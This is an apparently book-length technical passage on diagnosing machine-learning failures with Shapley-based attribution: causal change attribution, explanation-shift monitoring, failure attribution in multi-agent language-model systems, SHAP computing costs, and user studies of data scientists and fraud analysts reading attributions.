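Loss attribution can only assign error to the model's input features, but many faults arise upstream of them. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) uses causal mechanisms rather than features as the players. The method starts from a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A variable's mechanism is its distribution given its direct causes. In a supply chain, for example, the mechanism for the inventory level might describe how much stock a retailer holds for a given demand forecast.

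The method compares data from before and after a change. A coalition T is a set of mechanisms that take their new form while the rest keep their old one, which gives the mixed distribution

$$P^T = \prod_{j \in T} \tilde{P}(X_j \mid PA_j) \prod_{j \notin T} P(X_j \mid PA_j)$$

where PA_j stands for the direct causes of X_j and the tilde marks the new mechanisms. The value of the coalition is some summary of the variable of interest under this distribution, such as the average inventory level. The method then takes the Shapley average over all orders in which the mechanisms could change.

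Budhathoki and colleagues tested this on simulated systems of two to five variables, in which one variable was the sum of the others plus noise and some of the averages shifted by known amounts. With 500 observations and linear regression, the right kind of model for this data, the estimated contributions differed from the true ones by a total of 0.29 on average, for shifts of 1 to 5. Boosted trees were less accurate, and their errors grew with the size of the shift. Sampling noise can also lead the method to assign a share to a mechanism that has not changed. To prevent this, Budhathoki and colleagues propose first testing each mechanism for a change and pooling the old and new data if none is found.

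They also applied the method to the difference in income between men and women in the 1994 United States census, assuming that education affects occupation and that both affect income. The method attributed almost all of the difference to men and women with the same education having different occupations. This is plausible, but there is no known answer to check it against.

The method needs no labels if the variable of interest is an input. An on-call engineer could use it to investigate why the share of new devices has risen, if someone drew the causal graph before the incident.

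*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to a model's performance. The players are again the mechanisms, but the value of a coalition is now the change in the model's average loss when only the mechanisms in it take their new form. No data exist for such a partly changed environment, so the method reweights labelled rows from the old environment to resemble it, using weights from classifiers trained to tell old rows from new ones. This requires labels from the new environment as well, and every value that occurs there must also have been possible in the old one.

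They show with a small example why the causal graph is necessary. A model predicts y as φx, and both variables have shifted upwards. In one version, y causes x and the distribution of y has changed. In the other, x causes y and the distribution of x has changed. The squared error rises by the same amount in both, but the increase should be attributed to y's mechanism in the first version and to x's in the second. In general, we cannot tell from observational data which variable causes the other.

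The same problem arises at the bank. When the table of familiar devices fails, the average log loss rises by 0.58, from 0.41 to 0.99. Suppose the engineer draws a graph in which the device feature and the address affect fraud, and assumes that one in ten payments from familiar devices would still be fraudulent, though she now sees no such payments. The Shapley calculation then attributes 0.21 of the increase to the distribution of devices and 0.37 to the relation between the features and fraud. The result would be the same, and correct, if honest customers had instead bought new phones.

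Now suppose she adds the device's true status to the graph as a cause of both fraud and the table entry. If the table has failed, only the mechanism that records the status has changed, so the method assigns the entire 0.58 to that mechanism and finds the fault. But to use this graph she needs another source for the true status, and she could simply compare that source with the table.

### Tests of performance attribution

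Zhang and colleagues first tested their method on generated data with known shifts. A hidden variable was strongly related to the outcome, and a logistic regression learned to rely on it through two of its three inputs. They then changed the relation between the hidden variable and the outcome, one of the input mechanisms, or both. When given the correct graph, the method attributed the changes in accuracy to the mechanisms that had shifted.

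Zhang and colleagues compared this with a procedure they designed themselves, based on ordinary SHAP. It finds the features whose distributions have changed, averages the absolute SHAP values of each on the new data, and scales these averages to add up to the loss in performance. The procedure failed completely because it could not attribute any of the loss to the mechanism behind the outcome. They acknowledge this flaw in their own procedure, so the comparison was rather one-sided. Still, an engineer looking for important features that had drifted might do something similar.

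Another test used handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label. An ordinary network relied on the colour, and when the relation between colour and label changed, the method attributed the loss of accuracy to that relation. A second network, trained to be robust to such changes, lost little accuracy, and the method attributed almost no loss to the relation. When the researchers ignored the causal graph and used each variable's separate distribution as the players, the results were not meaningful. The colours were as common as before, so the method attributed no loss to their distribution.

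The most practical test used intensive care records from the United States. The researchers trained a model on patients in the Midwest to predict who would die, then applied it to 250 patients in the South. They had removed many older patients from the training data, so they knew age was part of the problem. The model's Brier score, which measures error in predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5 percent, to the age distribution. Adding older patients to the training data improved performance in the South by 10.8 percent, more than retraining on the combined data or on the 250 southern patients alone.

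This is one of the few experiments in which an attribution led to a repair and someone measured the result. Its weakness is that only the age shift was known, so nobody could check the other 70 percent. The graph also came partly from an algorithm applied to the same kind of data.

Zhang and colleagues report that if the graph is wrong, blame spreads to mechanisms that have not changed. Newer methods still depend on a correct graph. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) offers another way to estimate the contributions, but assumes that the graph is the same before and after the change. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) describes the approach of Budhathoki and colleagues as starting from a "correctly assumed causal graph". Some faults violate the assumption of a constant graph. For example, if a software release fills the device feature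 from the wrong column, the feature has new causes and the old graph no longer applies.

### Working without labels

An engineer who cannot wait for labels can still monitor how the model's attributions change. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) compute SHAP values for reference cases and new cases, then train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model is using its features much as before. If it succeeds, its coefficients show which features' SHAP values have changed.

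This can reveal changes invisible in each feature separately. In one test, the outcome was the product of two features plus a little noise, and the correlation between the features rose from 0 to 0.2. A standard statistical test on 50,000 samples found no change in either feature but a very clear change in the SHAP values. For an exact product of two features with mean zero, each feature's SHAP value is x₁x₂/2, whose average rises from 0 to 0.1. The detector also ignores changes in features the model does not use, which would set off many ordinary drift alarms.

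Monitoring SHAP values for changes can still raise false alarms. Mougan and colleagues present a model that correctly predicts x₁ + x₂, where x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2. If the ranges are swapped, the distribution of predictions stays the same but the SHAP values change. They consider it an advantage that their method detects this change. But the model is exactly as accurate as before, so for an engineer looking for errors it is a false alarm.

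Mougan and colleagues tested their method on census data. They trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict who had a long commute, then compared its SHAP values there with those for 2018 data from other states and Puerto Rico. The largest difference was in Puerto Rico, mainly because of citizenship status. This comparison usefully describes how the populations differ in ways that affect the model's output, but it does not show whether the predictions became worse. Mougan and colleagues say that their method cannot detect a change in the relation between features and outcome, or predict a loss of performance. At the bank, it would raise the same alarm on all three days when every device looks new.

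Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, try to estimate the harm as well. They argue that an important feature may drift without harming performance if the model is robust to that change, and that attributions can be unreliable on drifted data. They also consider it unrealistic to expect complete knowledge of the causal mechanisms.

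Their method, Explanatory Performance Estimation, uses optimal transport to pair new rows with old ones so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. The old partner serves as a guess at what the new case would have looked like before the shift. A coalition is then a set of features that keep their new values, while the others take the old partner's values.

Suppose the device table has failed, and the method explains a payment with a = 1 and b = 1. Half of the payment's old partners have a familiar device and half have a new one, and all have an unfamiliar address. The average score is 0.5 with no features shifted. Shifting the device feature raises it to 0.9, and shifting the address feature has no effect. The device therefore receives 0.4 and the address 0. Ordinary SHAP would also give a share to the address, even though the address has not changed.

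The old rows have labels, so one can estimate the new loss by assuming that each case keeps the label of its old partner. This is reasonable if the shift only changed how the system records a case, as when dirt on a camera lens spoils part of an image. For the failed table, this method gives the correct average loss of 0.99. But if every device really is new and fraud is as common as it usually is with new devices, the true loss is only 0.50, and the estimate is far too high. Importance weighting gives 0.50 in both cases, so its estimate is far too low for the failed table. Leest and colleagues found the same pattern in their music streaming data.

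Decker and colleagues report that their method did better than several alternatives on images, sound recordings and tables with simulated data errors, hardware damage and selection bias. Simulated damage satisfies the assumption because the researchers alter an example and keep its label. An engineer responding to a real alert does not know whether the assumption holds. To know that, she would have to know whether the recording or the world had changed, which is a large part of the diagnosis. Decker and colleagues also cite proofs that nobody can estimate performance without labels if any kind of shift is possible.

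### Finding the agent that caused a failure

When a system of several language-model agents fails at a task, the developer wants to know which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. Each agent is a program in which a language model plans, uses tools and sends messages to the others. The decisive mistake can be hard to find because the log may be long and one early mistake can make every later step look wrong.

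*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this problem. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best of three automated methods identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 percent, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, were also too inaccurate for practical use. These models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to the accuracy of current models.

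The scores also depend on how close an answer must be to count as correct. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a later benchmark, reports both the share of exactly correct steps and a more lenient score that also counts steps within a fixed distance of the right one. The lenient score is reasonable for a developer who will read the surrounding log anyway.

A more basic problem is that annotators have to judge afterwards what caused a failure. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a dataset that avoids this by planting the errors. Its creators took successful runs, inserted an error at a chosen step, and kept only the runs that then failed. The dataset contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks and covers 18 types of error. The cause of each failure is known, as with the planted faults in image classifiers, but inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than those that agents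 make on their own.

*BLADE* (2026) uses part of this benchmark but removes data that would reveal where the errors were inserted. It also withholds the correct answer to the task from the methods it compares. Both precautions matter for real use, where a developer often lacks that answer, just as the bank lacks the label.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that people can reasonably blame different steps for the same failure, and that language models did poorly in earlier studies largely because the benchmarks accept only one answer. Suppose a research agent reports a wrong figure and a checking agent approves it. Correcting either agent would have saved the task, but a benchmark that accepts only the research agent's step would mark the answer "the checker" wrong, even though a developer might well prefer to repair the checker.

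Shapley values handle this case naturally. The players are the agents, and a coalition is worth 1 if correcting its members makes the task succeed and 0 otherwise. Each agent then receives 1/2. However, the calculation requires knowing the outcome under each set of corrections, which usually means rerunning the system, and the agents may behave differently each time. It also gives only a share for each agent and does not identify the step where the error occurred.

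*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) attributes earlier methods' low accuracy on the Who&When and TRAIL benchmarks to their reliance on correlations, which leads them to confuse symptoms with causes. It therefore combines Shapley values, which divide responsibility among the agents, with causal inference to identify the critical steps.

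*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents SLIC, a method that approximates the agents' Shapley values with about as few model calls as a language model that judges all the contributions at once. On 50 medical questions, the total absolute difference from the exact values was 6.61 for SLIC and 12.90 for the judge. With four agents, SLIC cost 93 percent less than the full Shapley calculation. These results show that SLIC measures contributions to an answer more accurately than the judge does. But the test compared both methods only with exact Shapley values and included no known faults, so it does not show whether the agent with the lowest contribution is the one that needs repair.

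## Computing cost and delay

Shapley's formula requires a value for every coalition, whether it divides a prediction, a loss or the responsibility for a failed task. The fraud model has four coalitions, and each extra feature doubles the number. The table is based on 100 model runs per coalition, one for each background row, and a computer that completes 100,000 runs per second.

| Features | Coalitions | Model runs | Time for one exact explanation |
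|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 1 second |
| 16 | 65,536 | 6.6 million | 66 seconds |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 105 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 107 billion | 12 days |
| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 110 quadrillion | 36,000 years |

Calculating one feature's exact attribution takes as many model runs as calculating all of them, because they all use the same coalition values. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible above 20 features.

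### Models with a shortcut

For some models, software can compute exact SHAP values without evaluating every coalition of features. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that, when features are independent, SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time if and only if the model's average output can be.

The fraud model illustrates the idea behind the proof. Each feature is 1 in half of the background data. If we raise both probabilities to 0.75, the average score becomes 0.64375, which is the mean of the four coalition values (0.425, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.9). The two match because a probability of 0.75 is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each feature, keeping its actual value of 1 on heads and drawing from the background on tails. A single average therefore covers every coalition. Biased coins give more weight to larger or smaller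 coalitions, and with enough different biases, we can solve for the total value of the coalitions of each size. Shapley's formula needs only these totals, calculated with the feature of interest present and absent.

The average output is easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees. Each input follows one path through a tree, so one can multiply the value at the end of each path by the path's probability and add up the results. The average is also easy to compute for a sum of trees. For logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid (S-shaped) units, Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing the average is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle. Computer scientists widely believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can do that.

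SHAP values are hard to compute for the probability that logistic regression outputs, even though the model only applies an S-shaped curve to a weighted sum. They are easy to compute for the weighted sum itself, called the log-odds, because it is linear. Similarly, there is a shortcut for computing SHAP values for the raw score of boosted trees, which is a sum of trees. There is no general shortcut for their probability, because that task includes logistic regression as a special case. An engineer can therefore save a lot of time by explaining the raw score, but the SHAP values will not be in units of probability.

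The shortcut also depends on the value function. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, extended the analysis to marginal SHAP values without assuming independent features. Together with the earlier results, their work gives the following picture when the distribution of the features comes from a finite dataset:

| What the engineer explains | Marginal SHAP values | Conditional SHAP values |
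|---|---|---|
| Output of a linear regression | Polynomial time | Hard |
| Output of a tree, or summed score of many trees | Polynomial time | Hard |
| Class chosen by an ensemble of trees | Hard | Hard |
| Output of a neural network with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard |

If the bank uses boosted trees, it can quickly compute marginal SHAP values for the score, but the fast method does not apply to the decision to block.

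These results describe how the work grows in the worst case. A small model can still be manageable, since a logistic regression with ten features has only 1,024 coalitions. The results also do not rule out estimates. If a model's output is between 0 and 1, the number of random samples needed to estimate one feature's attribution to a fixed accuracy, such as 0.01, does not depend on the number of features.

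Small or nearly equal SHAP values are harder to estimate. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) studies models that accept an input if any rule in a list applies, like a bank's list of reasons to block a payment. Under widely believed assumptions, no efficient algorithm can estimate the SHAP values of all such models to within a small percentage of their true size, even when each rule has at most two conditions. An efficient algorithm also cannot always determine which of two features has the larger value. These are worst-case results, but near-ties also made rankings unstable in the repeated runs.

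Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) show in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* that exact SHAP values are feasible to compute for binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all −1 or 1, if the layers are narrow. The computation remains hard for wide binarized networks, even those with only a few layers. *Verified SHAP* (2026) instead computes provable bounds on a network's exact SHAP values, which could be enough for an engineer who only needs to know whether a value is positive. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) mentions exact algorithms for graph neural networks and Gaussian processes, but for an arbitrary model with many features, the software has to estimate the values.

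### Sampling random orders

The simplest estimator, permutation sampling, follows the definition of the SHAP value:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Start from the average output and reveal the features one at a time.
3. Record how much each feature changes the expected output.
4. Repeat with many orders and average the changes.

Each ordering of d features requires d + 1 coalition values and gives one change in value per feature. Sampling orderings works with any model, but the resulting estimates contain random error.

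Following each random feature order with its reverse improves the estimates with little extra computation. *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) proves a claim in the SHAP software's manual that one order and its reverse give exact values if no interaction involves more than two features. When two features interact, a single order assigns the whole effect of the interaction to the feature that comes later. The reverse order assigns it to the other feature, so averaging the two gives each feature half, as Shapley's rule requires.

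Averaging one order and its reverse can fail with three features. Suppose a score rises by 0.3 only when three conditions, one per feature, all hold. The exact SHAP values, measured from a case where none of them holds, are 0.1 each. One order gives the entire 0.3 to the last feature and the reverse order gives it to the first, so the averaged estimates are 0.15, 0 and 0.15. An engineer who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the middle feature had no effect. Averaging over more pairs of orders corrects this.

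### Kernel SHAP's regression

Kernel SHAP finds the same values by fitting a linear formula to the coalition values. It chooses the numbers φ that minimise

$$\sum_{S} \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)} \Bigl[v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Bigr]^2$$

where S runs over all coalitions except the empty and the full one, and the φ must add up to the difference between the actual and the average output. The fraction gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions, which show most clearly what a single feature does. With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

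In the fraud example, only the two single-feature coalitions enter the sum, with equal weights. Knowing a raises the expected score by 0.325, and knowing b raises it by 0.075. These add up to 0.4, which is 0.075 short of the required total of 0.475. The best fit divides the missing 0.075 equally between the two features, which gives the exact SHAP values of 0.3625 for a and 0.1125 for b.

When Kernel SHAP samples coalitions, it usually favours those with large weights. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that the resulting error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sampled coalitions. As with background rows, halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples.

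In a test with four features, the formula for the size of the error was already accurate at 256 sampled coalitions, the smallest number tried. The test used up to 65,536 samples and repeated each estimate 1,000 times. With this formula, software can estimate the error from the samples it already has, without running the explanation again. But four features give only 14 coalitions to sample from, so 256 samples cover most of them many times. The formula may need far more samples when a model has 50 features.

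Sampling the background rows adds its own error. If the software runs every coalition on every row, halving both errors takes four times as many of each, and therefore 16 times as many model runs. Permutation sampling can instead draw a new background row for each feature order, and then four times as many runs are enough.

### What TreeSHAP computes

TreeSHAP, by Scott Lundberg and co-authors, avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees. It follows all coalitions through a tree together instead of running the model separately for each one. Its running time is proportional to

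$$T L D^2$$

where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the maximum depth. The number of features does not appear.

For 500 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of six, the TreeSHAP formula gives about 1.2 million steps. Kernel SHAP with 102,400 model runs takes about 307 million steps, because each run follows 500 paths of six splits. These counts show why TreeSHAP is attractive when an explanation has to be ready quickly, but they do not predict the exact difference in speed because they ignore memory access and parallel hardware.

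TreeSHAP works only for tree-based models, and its original version uses an unusual value function. When a tree splits on an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training cases. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that this method does not always give the conditional SHAP values it was meant to compute. They also prove that no algorithm can compute those values in polynomial time if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true.

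The difference can be large when features are correlated. Suppose, for the same fraud model and blocked payment, that half of all payments come from new devices, and that the address is unfamiliar for 80 percent of those payments and 20 percent of the others. The model can be stored as a tree that splits first on the device or first on the address, and both trees return the same score for every payment.

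| Method | New device | Unfamiliar address |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP values | 0.340 | 0.090 |
| Conditional SHAP values | 0.265 | 0.165 |
| Original TreeSHAP, device split first | 0.385 | 0.045 |
| Original TreeSHAP, address split first | 0.220 | 0.210 |

The two TreeSHAP results differ even though the trees make identical predictions. If retraining changes only the order of the splits, an engineer could mistake the resulting difference in attributions for a fault in the address feed.

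A second version of TreeSHAP uses background data and computes exact marginal values for that data. It visits each leaf at most once per background row, so the example with 500 trees and 100 rows needs up to 3.2 million visits. The two versions probably explain why Mayer and Wüthrich describe TreeSHAP as conditional, while Marzouk and colleagues say that it typically computes marginal values. An engineer has to know which version her software uses before she compares TreeSHAP with another estimator.

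### Training a second model to explain the first

A learned explainer does most of its computation in advance, during training. FastSHAP, for example, trains a neural network to take an input and return all its SHAP values in one pass. Training repeatedly draws an input and some coalitions, runs the original model, and adjusts the explainer to reduce the same weighted error that Kernel SHAP minimises. This procedure doesn't require computing correct SHAP values for the training examples.

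After training, an explanation takes about as much computation as one prediction by a network of that size. Training itself can still take a lot of computation. If it takes 100 million model runs, for example, the same number of runs would produce about 1,000 Kernel SHAP explanations with 102,400 runs each. Training is worthwhile for a bank that explains the same model's predictions for thousands of payments a day, but not for an engineer who wants to examine 50 predictions once.

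A learned explainer is fast, but it does not guarantee accuracy for individual inputs. It may work well on average but badly on the payments that matter during an incident, because a fault can produce inputs unlike any in its training data. The software can make the attributions add up to the right total by dividing any gap equally among the features, so a correct total does not show that the individual values are right. The explainer is also trained for one version of the model and one set of background data. If the on-call engineer rolls the model back, she needs the explainer trained for the older version. A sensible precaution is to explain a few of the affected predictions with a slower estimator and compare the results.

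### A day of computing for 9,000 explanations

Hwang and colleagues report one of the few timings that can be related directly to the number of model runs. On a single NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre GPU, explaining 9,000 test rows of Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours, or 9.6 seconds per explanation. Each explanation used up to 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows, so it needed up to 102,400 model runs, or about 10,700 per second.

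If the bank allowed 50 milliseconds for an explanation, 9.6 seconds would be 192 times the limit. At the same rate, the model could run about 530 times in 50 milliseconds, enough for only five coalitions with 100 background rows each or 53 with ten rows each. With 1,600 background rows, which made the top three features much more stable, an explanation would take about two and a half minutes.

The 9.6 seconds is an average from one large batch, so a single explanation computed on its own could take more or less time. The timing also covers only one configuration, which used general-purpose estimators for all five types of model. Hwang and colleagues chose these to make the results comparable, and they note that model-specific methods can be faster. An engineer would normally use one such method, TreeSHAP, for the tree models. The result is more relevant to neural networks, which have no equivalent.

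The time per explanation also determines how much hardware the bank needs. At 9.6 seconds each, explaining a million payments a day would take 111 such GPUs. If the bank explained only the 5,000 payments it blocked, one GPU would finish in about 13 hours. The customer does not have to wait for this, because the bank can block the payment at once and show the explanation to an analyst ten seconds later.

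### Faster estimates and different top features

Several newer methods are designed to be more accurate with the same number of model runs. Christopher Musco and R. Teal Witter's leverage-score sampling chooses coalitions according to how much each can influence Kernel SHAP's regression. Compress then explain (CTE) chooses the background rows more carefully, but it had mixed results in experiments by Hwang and colleagues.

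*SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports measured time savings. Its method draws a small batch of coalitions, solves a version of Kernel SHAP's regression for it, and combines the result with the previous estimate. It stops when the largest standard error is a small fraction of the range of the estimates. A variant, Stable-SIM-Shapley, also discards unusually noisy batches.

They compared the methods on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i5-12600KF processor and an NVIDIA RTX 2060 graphics card, repeating each experiment 100 times. These are the results for local explanations:

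| Dataset and model | Kernel SHAP | Stable-SIM-Shapley | Time saved | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing, XGBoost | 12.62 s | 8.59 s | 32% | 0.96 |
| German credit, CatBoost | 3.11 s | 0.45 s | 86% | 0.98 |
| Bank marketing, CatBoost | 7.49 s | 2.30 s | 69% | 0.98 |
| Airbnb prices, neural network | 3.20 s | 1.62 s | 49% | 0.91 |

XGBoost and CatBoost both produce boosted trees. Even the fastest computation took nine times longer than 50 milliseconds. The experiments also used a form of loss attribution, which the bank could not compute during a request however fast the method ran, but ordinary SHAP values should take a similar time to compute.

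The most important features can differ even when the correlation is 0.91 or more. Fan and colleagues applied the methods to a model that predicts in-hospital deaths among emergency patients. For a local explanation, Kernel SHAP and Stable-SIM-Shapley shared six of their top ten features. In the overall ranking, SIM-Shapley and Stable-SIM-Shapley shared only two, age and complicated hypertension.

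An emergency physician found the top features consistent with medical knowledge, but this does not show which list describes the model better, because many symptoms and illnesses could plausibly predict death. Some of the disagreement may come from features with nearly equal values. An engineer who wants to save time this way should measure the overlap among the top features as well as the correlation.

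### One explanation of a long prompt

When the features are the tokens of a prompt, exact calculation is infeasible because a prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 10^301 coalitions. Sampling is also slow. Suppose the value of a coalition is the probability that the language model assigns to its original answer when a placeholder replaces the absent tokens. One random order and its reverse then require 2,000 passes through the model, which would take 100 seconds at 50 milliseconds per pass.

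Fifty such pairs would take about 100,000 passes, or 83 minutes if they ran one after another. The model would process 100 million tokens to explain one answer, which would cost $100 at $1 per million tokens. Running the passes in parallel reduces the delay but not the computation.

Grouping tokens reduces both computation and delay. If an engineer divides the prompt into 20 sections, going through them in one order and then in reverse takes 40 model passes, or two seconds. Fifty such pairs of orders take about a minute and a half. She loses the detail within each section, but she can divide the section with the largest value and repeat the calculation for its parts. This can miss a word if another word in the same section cancels its effect.

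### Matching the estimator to the deadline

| Deadline | Methods that may be fast enough | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Within the request | Exact formula for a linear model, TreeSHAP, a learned explainer | Unfamiliar value function, or poor accuracy on unusual inputs |
| Minutes to hours after an alert | Kernel SHAP or permutation sampling on a small set of predictions | Random error, and rare faults missing from the sample |
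| Days to months later | Repeated runs, larger backgrounds, loss attribution, several retrained models | The fault has been causing errors in the meantime |

The size of the model determines whether TreeSHAP or a learned explainer can meet the first deadline. When there is no label, their speed helps more with monitoring than with diagnosis. The bank can store attributions for every payment, so it already has yesterday's values when an alert fires.

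During an incident, an engineer might explain 50 predictions from each of two days. At 9.6 seconds per explanation, this takes 16 minutes on one GPU. Running each explanation five times to measure the random error takes 80 minutes, so she may prefer to run each one once and repeat only those that would change her next step.

If she already suspects the device feature, she can change it directly and rerun the model. Doing this for 10,000 recent payments takes 10,000 model runs, about a tenth as many as one Kernel SHAP explanation with 100 background rows.

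## Studies of people using attributions to find errors

Even an attribution that arrives in time helps only if the person reading it draws the right conclusion. Researchers have tested this with data scientists, fraud analysts, clinicians and members of the public. Their studies often merge three outcomes:

- Trust: how far a person believes the model or is willing to use it.
- Recognition: whether she notices that a particular prediction is wrong.
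- Identification: whether she finds the fault behind the error.

An attribution can improve one of these without improving the others. Suppose the bank's table of familiar devices has failed, and an analyst sees that the new device has a SHAP value of 0.3625 for the blocked payment. A new device is a sensible reason for suspicion, so the attribution may increase her trust in the model. The payment still looks fraudulent to her, and she has no reason to check the table.

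The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that user studies typically measure how well people do a task, whether they know when to trust the model, or how much they say they understand and trust it. It does not list finding faults among these typical measures.

### Data scientists looking for flawed data

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), tested whether people could identify problems. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company census records and a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. Five used SHAP to examine boosted trees, and the other six used a generalized additive model, whose one-feature terms can be plotted directly. The two models were about equally accurate.

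The researchers built in six problems that other data scientists had described in interviews, and asked questions that directed participants to each one.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10 percent of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two separate features | 3 of 11 |
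| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Training data from 1994, which may not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
| Explanations of 20 misclassified people, too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed 2.5 problems on average, although Kaur and colleagues counted any mention of confusion or suspicion as a success. This average overstates how much the attributions helped, because an experienced data scientist could raise the last two problems without looking at an attribution. Participants noticed the four flaws in the data 11 times out of a possible 44, an average of one per person.

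The false ages made predicted income jump at 38. One SHAP user compared average incomes in the data, found the same pattern and concluded "All's good!" The model had learned from the corrupted data, so the attribution was probably correct, and checking it against the same data could not expose the fault.

Participants in this study missed most of the flaws, yet they were confident that they understood the charts, rating their understanding at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Everyone used a tool, so the study does not show whether SHAP helped or hindered them.

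Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to mention a suspicion and rated the model just as ready for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds gave it a favourable rating.

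Only 5.6 percent of participants could accurately say what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant. Participants who used the additive model read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP. Participants with more machine-learning experience were more reluctant to deploy the model.

Some of these difficulties may come from how the software summarises SHAP values. It usually ranks features by their average absolute SHAP value, which can hide a fault that affects few cases. For example, a feature with a SHAP value of 0.5 in one case out of 100 and zero in the rest has an average of only 0.005, although its range is 0.5.

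In the interview study *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) showed seven developers the usual ranking of features by average attribution, and then three others. These ranked features by the full range of their attributions, by the range without the top and bottom 5 percent, and by how often each feature was among the top three. In the census data, capital losses ranked eighth by average but second by range, because a few people had extreme losses.

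Five of the seven developers looked for features whose rank differed between the summaries. One developer, working with medical data, noticed patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20 and suspected missing or mistyped values. The researchers had not planted this problem, which makes it an encouraging example of attributions leading someone to a possible fault. But everyone saw the usual ranking first, so the extra time with the data may have helped.

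The additional rankings also made the developers less sure that they understood the model. Okeson and colleagues consider this an improvement because the developers had been overconfident. But several developers worried about the time needed to compare the rankings, and an on-call engineer has less time than they had.

### Fraud analysts reviewing payments

Two studies tested attributions on professional fraud analysts who review payments for an online retailer. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, first showed three analysts only the details of each payment, then added the model's score, and finally the six features with the largest attributions. The attributions came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree-based models.

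Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022). They lowered the share of fraudulent payments from half to 15 percent, the actual rate among payments sent for review, and let analysts pass doubtful payments to a senior colleague. They also added two placebo conditions, in which the "explanation" listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

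They also measured lost revenue, which is the money the retailer lost through wrong decisions as a share of what it would have earned with perfect ones. By this measure, approving a fraudulent payment costs more than blocking an honest one.

| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Time, 2022 | Lost revenue, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
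| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
| With random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

In the first study, analysts were 8.7 percentage points more accurate with the score and SHAP than with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this improvement as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues themselves report that it was not. With samples of 200 and 300 payments, the true effect of SHAP could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 18 points. The analysts also used the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Even with SHAP, they were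 slightly less accurate than with the payment details alone.

The second study used 500 payments per condition and found that no explanation significantly improved accuracy or reduced lost revenue. Analysts took 16 seconds longer per payment with SHAP than with the score alone, a statistically significant difference. These times appear to include a ten-minute penalty for each payment passed to a senior colleague, which would explain about 6 of the 16 seconds. Random features did about as well as the real explanations.

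Accuracy is a poor measure in the second study because an analyst who approved every payment would be right 85 percent of the time, more often than the study's analysts were in any condition. The results for lost revenue are therefore more informative.

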